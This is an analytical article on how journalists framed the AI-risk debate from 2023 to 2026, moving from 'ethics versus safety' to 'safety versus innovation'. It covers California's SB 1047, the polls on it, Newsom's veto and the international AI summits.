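# From ethics versus safety to safety versus innovation: how the AI debate was reported after 2024

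## The two-camp story of 2023 and how a news frame is recognised

Public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Many news stories in 2023 sorted AI's critics into two quarrelling camps. One camp worried about harm that AI systems were already doing, for instance through biased decisions in hiring or policing. The other worried that far more capable systems might one day cause a catastrophe or escape human control. From 2024, the prominent stories instead showed safety advocates facing companies, investors and governments that talked about innovation and competition with China. This was the pattern in coverage of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and later of the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

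People who follow the field disagree about what happened to the dispute between the ethics and safety camps. Some think the main divide shifted to safety versus innovation, and some think the ethics camp lost its place in the debate. Others think the two camps became allies, or that they still want different things regardless of what newspapers report.

### The camps, and the people outside them

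The ethics camp consists of researchers and groups mainly concerned with the present harms of AI: discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour, and power concentrated in a few corporations. Its members include Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); Margaret Mitchell, another former Google researcher; Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; and the AI Now Institute, a policy group in New York.

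The safety camp consists of researchers and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. "Catastrophic" here covers mass casualties or very large damage, not only human extinction. The camp's best-known scientists are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. The camp's organisations include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs.

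Many people fit neither description. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the stereotype of each camp in order to challenge it. They name groups that neither stereotype covers, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and accelerationists, who want companies to build and deploy AI as fast as possible with few restrictions. They also object to the names "ethics" and "safety" because the two overlap. Discrimination by a police system is a safety issue for the person it harms, and much safety work rests on longtermism, the ethical position that people in the far future count as much as people now.

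The research overlaps as well. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found a large body of safety work on problems of current systems, such as adversarial robustness (whether a system holds up when someone tries to trick it). The two fields also seldom attack each other in print. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers and used an AI model to score how each one treated the other field. The model put 95.4% of them under "disengagement" and only 32 papers under "radical confrontation". The first figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and a paper on credit scoring, for example, has little reason to. The second figure is more informative. Whatever people were writing in open letters and on social media, open hostility was rare in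 the research literature, though somewhat more common on the ethics side.

### The quarrel of 2023

The two-camp description predates the events that made it famous. Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022), a reprinted article, already described "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". It also included a concession from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that some people working on long-term AI policy tend to ignore or minimise the immediate harms.

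An open letter in late March 2023 turned this specialists' feud into general news. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), whose signatories included Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The letter's first reference was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. On 31 March the four replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with a few of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

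Two months later, Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the technology. The company heads' support immediately raised suspicion, and Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

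Bristow and colleagues describe what each camp was supposed to believe by then. The stereotypical ethicist traces the problem to social prejudice and inequality, which software reproduces and amplifies. She thinks the excitement about recent AI is unjustified and holds developers responsible for what they build. Her opponent, the "doomer", thinks the problem is technical, because nobody knows how to specify human goals in code well enough for a very powerful system to follow them safely. He thinks the excitement is justified, believes that competition between firms and states limits developers' choices, and takes his morals from longtermism and from effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources.

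The two-camp story depended on the charge that talk of extinction is a distraction. In the words of the DAIR statement, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." The argument is roughly that money, talent and legislators' attention are limited, and that a subject as vivid as extinction draws them away from people whom AI already harms, who are often poor or belong to minorities. On this view, companies benefit, because a product that might end the world must be a powerful one, and because rules about imaginary future machines cost them nothing today. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats this argument as one of two tensions that still limit collaboration between the fields. It also describes a deeper difference over alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, which one field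 sees as a problem of control and the other as a problem of justice.

Safety researchers had two replies. One was that if the danger is real, working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The other was that public attention isn't fixed, because concern about one AI risk may increase concern about another. Bristow and colleagues cite attempts to test this as examples of the research they would like to see, but they do not treat the question as settled.

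The documents only partly fit the two-camp story. The DAIR statement goes too far in saying that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which the statement lists as exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and concentrated power. The letter's second paragraph raises questions about propaganda and lost jobs, and it later asks for watermarking and for liability when AI causes harm. Hendrycks's press release also has a line about harms that people already feel, though a line does not amount to a programme. But the pause letter and the DAIR statement called for different laws. The letter's main demand was a halt to training, while the statement called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do.

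Not every journalist divided the debate in two. On the day of the DAIR reply, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) listed five areas of criticism: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. In June, Meyer (2023) counted at least three extreme positions in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*. In September, Schneier on Security's essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three factions.

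### Four questions to ask of a news story

Communication researchers call the pattern in such stories a frame. The standard definition comes from the political scientist Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), which says that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", that is, more noticeable and easier to remember. A frame can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though one story need not do all four. In Entman's example, American foreign news during the Cold War presented a civil war abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

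What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the safe programme as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it. When they said 400 would die under the same programme, 22% did. Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers, who bring their own beliefs.

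He also warns against judging a text by counting its positive and negative remarks. A reporter can include scattered facts from the opposing side and leave the dominant frame untouched, so a single quotation from an ethics researcher near the end of a story proves little. For news about AI, his account comes down to four questions:

1. Who are the sides?
2. What is at stake?
3. Whom does the reporter quote?
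4. What decision is pending?

The first two cover Entman's problem, cause and judgement, and the last covers his remedy. The third follows from his remark that a news frame is "the imprint of power", a record of which people and interests competed to dominate the text.

A typical story from 2023 shows how the questions work. *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley*, by De Vynck, appeared in the Washington Post that May, just after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified in Congress. The sides are people who think machines might overrun humanity and researchers who call this a distraction. The first group sees human survival at stake, while the second is concerned with present problems: racist and sexist output, copyright, privacy, surveillance, hacking and autonomous weapons. De Vynck quotes Altman, Hinton, Musk, the head of Google, the head of the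 question-and-answer site Quora, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere's research lab, a group of Microsoft researchers, and the DAIR statement, but no legislators. The companies do not form a side either, because their executives and engineers hold positions across the argument.

The fourth question has almost no answer in the story. Altman calls for regulation and the pause letter gets a few paragraphs, but no vote is pending. That leaves room for people who don't fit neatly into either camp. Aguirre, whom a strict two-camp story would cast as the doomer, says loss of control is worth worrying about along with present-day problems.

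### Why a bill produces two sides

A research dispute can stay open for years and include many positions, but a bill has a text and a deadline, and legislators must vote yes or no before a governor signs or vetoes it. Companies and campaign groups that want to influence the result have to declare their positions before then, and reporters can use their letters to list supporters and opponents. Someone who thinks the bill addresses the wrong harm altogether fits on neither list, so reporters can easily leave them out of the story.

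Entman describes something similar in the months before the Gulf War of 1991. American leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later. Critics who wanted neither were not newsworthy by ordinary standards. Without publicity they won few supporters, so leaders felt no pressure to widen the choice. Applying this single case about war to AI bills is an inference, but the OpenAI crisis of November 2023 fits it reasonably well. The board had dismissed Altman, and the immediate question was whether he would return. The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'* complained that commentary divided people into those who saw AI as a threat and those who saw it as an opportunity. This division had no obvious place for the ethics camp.

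Elections also tend to reduce many positions to two sides. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the 2026 US midterms, Gage (2026) distinguishes six factions, with AI Safety and AI Ethics listed separately, and objects that labelling campaign groups "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety" hides these factions. But the debate does not always reduce to two sides. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), which covered a December 2026 panel on federal AI legislation, reported three distinct positions from three speakers, all of whom wanted more oversight of AI.

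### Main events, February 2024 to December 2026

Much of the later legislative fight concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Broadband Breakfast, a telecommunications news site, covered it in three profiles: *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The main accounts of the elections and their aftermath are NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and the monthly review by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

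- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 17 May 2024: Governor Jared Polis signs Colorado's AI Act.
- 28–29 August 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 10–11 February 2025: Governments and companies meet at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
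- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier models, the most capable and costly general-purpose models of their time.
- 11 December 2025: President Donald Trump signs an executive order that creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- 12 February 2026: The White House declares its opposition to Utah's AI transparency bill, HB 286.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a framework for a single national AI standard.
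- 14 May 2026: Polis signs a replacement for Colorado's AI Act.
- 4 June 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a new draft by two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.
- June 2026: Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, loses a Democratic primary for Congress.
- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on a policy statement that federal rules can preempt state AI laws.
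- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, and Wiener wins a House seat.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand.
- November 2026: House members of both parties launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.
- 1 December 2026: A Utah legislator, a technology trade group and a privacy group debate preemption in Washington.

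## SB 1047: safety against innovation in the California fight

The best evidence that the main divide moved comes from California in 2024. By the summer, the loudest critics of state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 were venture capitalists, start-up founders and large AI companies, who complained that the bill would hurt a Californian industry and help China. Hinton and Bengio defended it. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), published in Fortune in July, opened with a "flashpoint" between people who wanted AI regulated for safety and people who feared that regulation would stifle innovation. That opening left out ethicists who thought catastrophe was a distraction.

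The sides in the debate changed, as well as how reporters described them. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but it committed them to nothing in particular. Once safety advocates asked for a law with penalties, companies that had shared their warnings became their opponents. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reported for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047 a year after the statement.

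### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied only to the largest developers. It would have covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Developers who fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further, would also have had duties if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million. A state agency would have set the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to a $5 million model.

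The bill's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It included other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The text does not mention extinction or discrimination.

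A developer's duties came in three stages:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol and publish it with sensitive parts removed.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
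3. Once the model was in use, it had to hire an outside auditor every year, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

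Two other parts of the bill got less attention from opponents. It would have barred companies from silencing or punishing employees, including contractors, who told the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even from a company's smaller models. It would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but only if a later budget paid for it. The word "ethicists" appears once in the bill, in a list of people who might sit on that consortium. A separate nine-member board would have overseen the rules for frontier models, with seats reserved for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, for the industry and for open-source developers, but none for people who study bias or labour.

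### Ten rounds of amendment

Much of the argument about SB 1047 concerned versions of the bill that had since been amended. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended texts between March and August. The biggest changes came on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

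He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The older wording, which had little history in the courts, required developers to give reasonable assurance that a model posed no unreasonable risk. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. Developers already owe it to anyone their products might injure. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the change probably made the bill somewhat less rigorous on safety and added some legal certainty.

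According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), some people believed that the August changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass. Brookings thought the limit on enforcement mattered most, because the attorney general could now sue only when a critical harm had happened or was imminent. This slightly overstates the limit. The final text restricts financial penalties in roughly that way, but it still lets the attorney general ask a court to stop any violation. Calvin notes that, in practice, California courts grant such orders only when there is a threat of irreparable injury.

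### The opponents' case and the replies

The opponents' most general argument was that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. They said that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its maker to foresee, and that the person who applies it is better placed to prevent harm. Andrew Ng, a former head of the Google Brain research group, told Goldman that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation but that SB 1047 wasn't one. He wanted a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer* (2024), from the free-market think tank AEI, compared the bill to penalising car manufacturers for accidents.

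Wiener replied that other bills covered those uses and that "you can't do everything in one bill". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, had a better answer to the car comparison. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he said that technology firms feared liability that nearly every other American product already carries. Carmakers do pay when a defect they should have caught causes a crash. Still, the opponents were right that the bill regulated the making of models. Whether a law should do so is a real disagreement that the bill's text can't settle.

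Opponents had a good point about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify, but they overstated it. Meta warned that developers would stop releasing models if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, objected to the shutdown rule because nobody can switch off a model that other people have already downloaded. In June, Wiener had limited the rule to derivative models "controlled by a developer". Brookings shows that another phrase in the same provision stayed ambiguous until August, so Li's reading was arguable when she made it, though it was wrong about the bill that passed.

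The amendments only partly addressed Meta's worry. The duty of reasonable care covered copies that other people had altered cheaply, and according to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for under $2.50. A jury might have found it careless to publish a dangerous model at all. Kohler quotes Bengio's reply that this is the point of the law, because open release can do irreversible harm and terms of service that forbid illegal activity won't undo it.

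The claims about start-ups match the bill's text least well. More than 130 founders joined the start-up incubator Y Combinator in a letter warning that vague language could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of how much the training had cost. Under the final bill, a company had no duties as a developer unless it spent $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model. Even a careful report in The Markup described the cost and computing thresholds as alternatives, when a model had to pass both. The bill could still have hurt start-ups indirectly, since many build on free models that larger companies might have stopped releasing. In Goldman's story, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, raised another problem: coalitions of researchers and public bodies also train large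 models, and they are not big businesses.

The most lurid charge against the bill was that developers could go to prison, which Y Combinator's letter warned could happen if they failed to anticipate misuse. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to certify a model's safety before they had begun testing it, and might face perjury charges if someone later misused it. But perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, so a wrong prediction would not qualify, as Wiener pointed out. The perjury penalty was removed from the bill in August.

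Wiener wasn't always precise himself. In July he insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs". If Brookings is right about the earlier drafts, the bill at that time let the attorney general sue over negligent practices before any harm occurred.

China came last in most of these arguments but mattered a lot later. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. Hendrycks had argued that the bill would add little to most companies' burden because they were already doing safety tests under a federal executive order. Wiener responded to the related threat that companies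 would leave the state by saying that people had predicted the same about California's 2018 privacy law and it hadn't happened. Neither reply is really about China. No one can check Stoica's forecast, because the bill never became law.

OpenAI added that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Wiener said he had no confidence that the federal government would act, and that he would welcome a strong federal law in place of his own. The bill's text supports this, because one section does not apply where federal law preempts it.

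An argument from the ethics camp became a reason to reject the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the bill addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". She listed discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs among the demonstrable ones. Her complaint was close to the charge in the DAIR statement of 2023, but now Google and Meta were also opposing the bill. Lofgren may well have been sincere, but the distraction argument had become useful to companies, some of which were also lobbying against a bill on discrimination.

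### How the stories set up the sides

The four questions about a news frame are easy to answer for Goldman's story. The sides are safety experts and venture capitalists, and Wiener himself compared their fight to the one between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. The stakes are public safety on one side and innovation on the other, and the pending decision is a final vote in August. Goldman quotes Wiener, Encode Justice, Hendrycks, a16z, Y Combinator, Ng, the head of a small start-up, Hugging Face and Anthropic. She did warn that the gang-war comparison understated the issues, and she mentioned bias, privacy and the fear that regulation would entrench the biggest firms. By Entman's reasoning, though, a few such remarks do not change the main frame.

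The August report by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, also published by The Markup, framed the dispute somewhat differently. Its headline described Silicon Valley as trying to "kill" the bill. The report opened with letters from Meta, Google and Y Combinator, then set Hinton and Bengio against Li. The reporter then wrote at length about whistleblowers, above all Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures. The report also mentioned the 2021 protests at Google over the firing of the leaders of its Ethical AI team, as an earlier case of technology workers speaking out. It was mostly the companies that talked about "innovation", while the reporter focused on whether companies must answer to the public.

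After the veto, the Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) included both sides of the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) opened with "sweeping regulations on artificial intelligence", which emphasizes the burden of regulation.

These few stories may not be representative, but Kohler and Klaus (2024), who followed the debate closely, also found in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that people often presented the bill as a zero-sum trade-off between innovation and regulation. They thought this was mistaken, since most people on both sides wanted innovation and safety but disagreed about how likely the harms were.

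The participants encouraged the pairing of safety with innovation. Wiener's bill had "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its title, and he said in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that the two "can go hand in hand". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto because the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Wiener and the chamber disagreed about whether safety came at the expense of innovation, but both accepted that this was the question. Supporters and critics with other concerns had trouble getting into such a story. They included unions and women's groups, which backed the bill, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which objected to it.

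### The bills that drew less notice

SB 1047 was one of dozens of AI bills in California that year. Several dealt with the ethics camp's subjects. A CalMatters report, also carried by KQED, called the more targeted bills "significantly less publicized". Legislators passed three bills against deceptive election deepfakes, as well as bills on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, tools for detecting AI content and the risks of generative AI in government agencies.

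The main bill on discrimination, AB 2930, failed. It would have required developers to assess the impact of their systems and banned discriminatory AI in areas such as housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a fine of $25,000 per violation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied on it, and nearly 100 companies opposed it, including a health insurer and the dating app Bumble. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. The fight set civil rights against business costs. It involved the same technology companies as the fight over SB 1047, with a wider range of industries behind them, and it might have become the national story instead of SB 1047.

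Alex Hanna, the head of research at DAIR, complained to CalMatters that SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason", and said that legislators should have looked at facial recognition in criminal investigations, which had already led to racial discrimination. Her complaint supports the idea that the coverage had moved on from the ethics camp. It also shows that the old disagreement continued, because Hanna still thought, much as her colleagues had in 2023, that concern about catastrophe was crowding out concern about present harm. But Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, called the passage of Wiener's bill important progress.

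### Votes and polls

The bill passed the legislature by wide margins. FastDemocracy records a Senate vote of 32 to 1 on 21 May, an Assembly vote of 48 to 16 on 28 August, and a Senate vote of 30 to 9 on the amended text a day later. Wiener's same-day press releases give the last two as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine even though Wiener weakened the bill over the summer. Lobbying evidently increased opposition more than his concessions reduced it.

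The polls need more careful reading because nearly everyone who paid for one had a stake in the result. In July, *New Poll*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), found 59% of California voters in favour of the bill and 20% against. Among voters who worked in technology, 64% were in favour and 17% against. AIPI clearly favoured a strong bill, but its question included both sides. It described the bill as requiring safety tests, then set the danger of cyberattacks against opponents' claims that supporters were "fear mongering" and that the law would create red tape and push companies out of California (AIPI, 2024). In August, AIPI's *Poll* found 65% in favour and 25% against.

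The largest figure came from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which a co-sponsor of the bill commissioned. The poll surveyed registered voters across the country, not only in California. YouGov's *RV Omni 2024 September A* (2024) reports 1,136 interviews, with 80% for signing the bill and 20% for rejecting it. Nobody was undecided, so it seems that respondents had to pick one. In a poll released by opponents, 46% were against the bill and 28% for it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, mocked that poll's question as asking whether people wanted a horrible bill that would devastate innovation.

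Support for the bill ranged from 28% to 80%, depending on who asked and how. Kahneman and Tversky found the same effect with their question about an imaginary disease. The most trustworthy result comes from AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. AIPI's director wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. More than six in ten voters favoured the bill, two and a half times as many as opposed it. Respondents were reacting to a short summary, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly they felt. But it makes it hard to argue that the public had turned against AI safety by the end of the summer.

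### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". On their own, these passages suggest that he put innovation ahead of safety.

His main reason, though, was that he thought a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and a law covering only large models could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

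Newsom accepted the opponents' argument for regulating uses but not their argument for waiting. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that the state had no role in national security risks. His remark about small models would, if anything, justify a broader law. His concerns about high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data are also much closer to the ethics camp's than to a16z's. He said he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and listed deepfakes, privacy and disruption to jobs among the current dangers.

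Newsom may have been persuaded that the bill had the wrong design. Or he may have wanted to please an important industry and Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi who had publicly opposed the bill, and the argument about design gave him a respectable reason to veto it. We can't tell which from his veto message, though a year later he did sign Wiener's second bill on frontier models. In either case, "safety lost to innovation" describes the outcome better than it describes the reasons he gave.

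### Whether safety had lost

Some journalists declared the safety camp beaten before the bill had got far. Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* in May 2024, the week that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left the company. Sutskever had backed and then abandoned the attempt to remove Altman. Axios argued that accelerationists now controlled the industry's money and direction, and that the consensus in Silicon Valley was now to release AI quickly and widely. The ethicists had lost as well, although the dangers they had warned about had grown.

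The Axios account was fair about who ran the companies but premature about politics. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in the same month, and Axios acknowledged that both groups still had footholds in Washington. The safety camp seems to have gained some influence in the legislature while it was losing influence inside OpenAI.

In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a year-end review, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued instead that the safety camp had brought the defeat on itself. In her account, well-funded groups frightened the public and politicians with talk of extinction and used the fear to push for extreme rules, such as bans on open models of a kind already in use. When the rules became concrete, academics and small companies saw how the rules would hurt them and organised in opposition. Her two cautionary tales were SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act.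 After the veto, AEI offered a milder version of this argument, suggesting that a more measured conversation was replacing the story of catastrophe.

This is partly right. The early drafts did provoke some of the opposition, and Kohler and Klaus, who were sympathetic to the bill's aims, blamed the perjury penalty and the unfamiliar legal language for making it a target. The safety groups also wanted more than SB 1047 contained, so a suspicious founder had some reason to see the bill as a first step.

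But there is no record of the public or the legislature recoiling, as Weiss-Blatt's account requires. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, the most balanced poll showed clear support, and Newsom endorsed acting before a catastrophe. Some of the anger came from claims about jail and start-ups that the bill's text didn't support, and alarmism on the safety side can't explain those claims. The backlash she describes was real among investors, founders and many AI researchers, who were well placed to reach the governor.

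The defeat was also less lasting than either verdict implied. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects for online content about AI safety and that the movement had found new allies. By then, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump were backing super PACs (campaign groups that can raise unlimited money) that attacked people in the movement as "doomers".

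## Paris and Washington in 2025: safety against national advantage

Competition with China was one of many arguments in the fight over SB 1047. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, made national advantage its main reason for avoiding AI rules. Vice President JD Vance used this argument against European rules at an international summit in Paris in February, and by December the White House was using it against rules in American states.

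### Four summits

The Paris summit was the third in a series of government summits on AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's purpose as "the safe development of frontier AI". Later hosts dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name.

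| Summit | Title | Main theme | Final text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier models | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Seoul Declaration, plus a ministerial statement | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' text, without China |
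| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment and competition | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Spreading the benefits of AI | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and organisations at the close, including the US, China and the UK |

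The summits' final texts changed less neatly than their titles. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is best known for its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But the signatories also listed fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, and called all of these issues "critically important". They noted that AI already posed risks in housing, employment and justice, and recommended "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. The safety camp did better in the plan of work, where governments promised joint research and national policies on frontier risks but mostly welcomed efforts already under way elsewhere on the risks of everyday AI.

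In Seoul, leaders signed their declaration on 21 May 2024, the same day that the California Senate first passed SB 1047. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", which is close to what Wiener was saying in Sacramento. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the governments also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. Britain and the US have since renamed theirs. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU behind the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU behind the ministers' statement a day later. China is missing from both lists, including the longer one in the ministers' statement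 from the AI Seoul Summit (2024).

The Paris statement is an exception because its main promises mostly use the ethics camp's vocabulary. Adamson and Madhani (2025) quote them in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, an Associated Press (AP) story that Fortune carried. The signatories wanted to reduce digital divides, make AI sustainable, and protect human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer rights and intellectual property. They also wanted AI to be safe, but "safe" was one of seven adjectives in a list. When the US refused to sign, reporters mostly described a turn away from safety, though the statement covered inclusion more than catastrophe.

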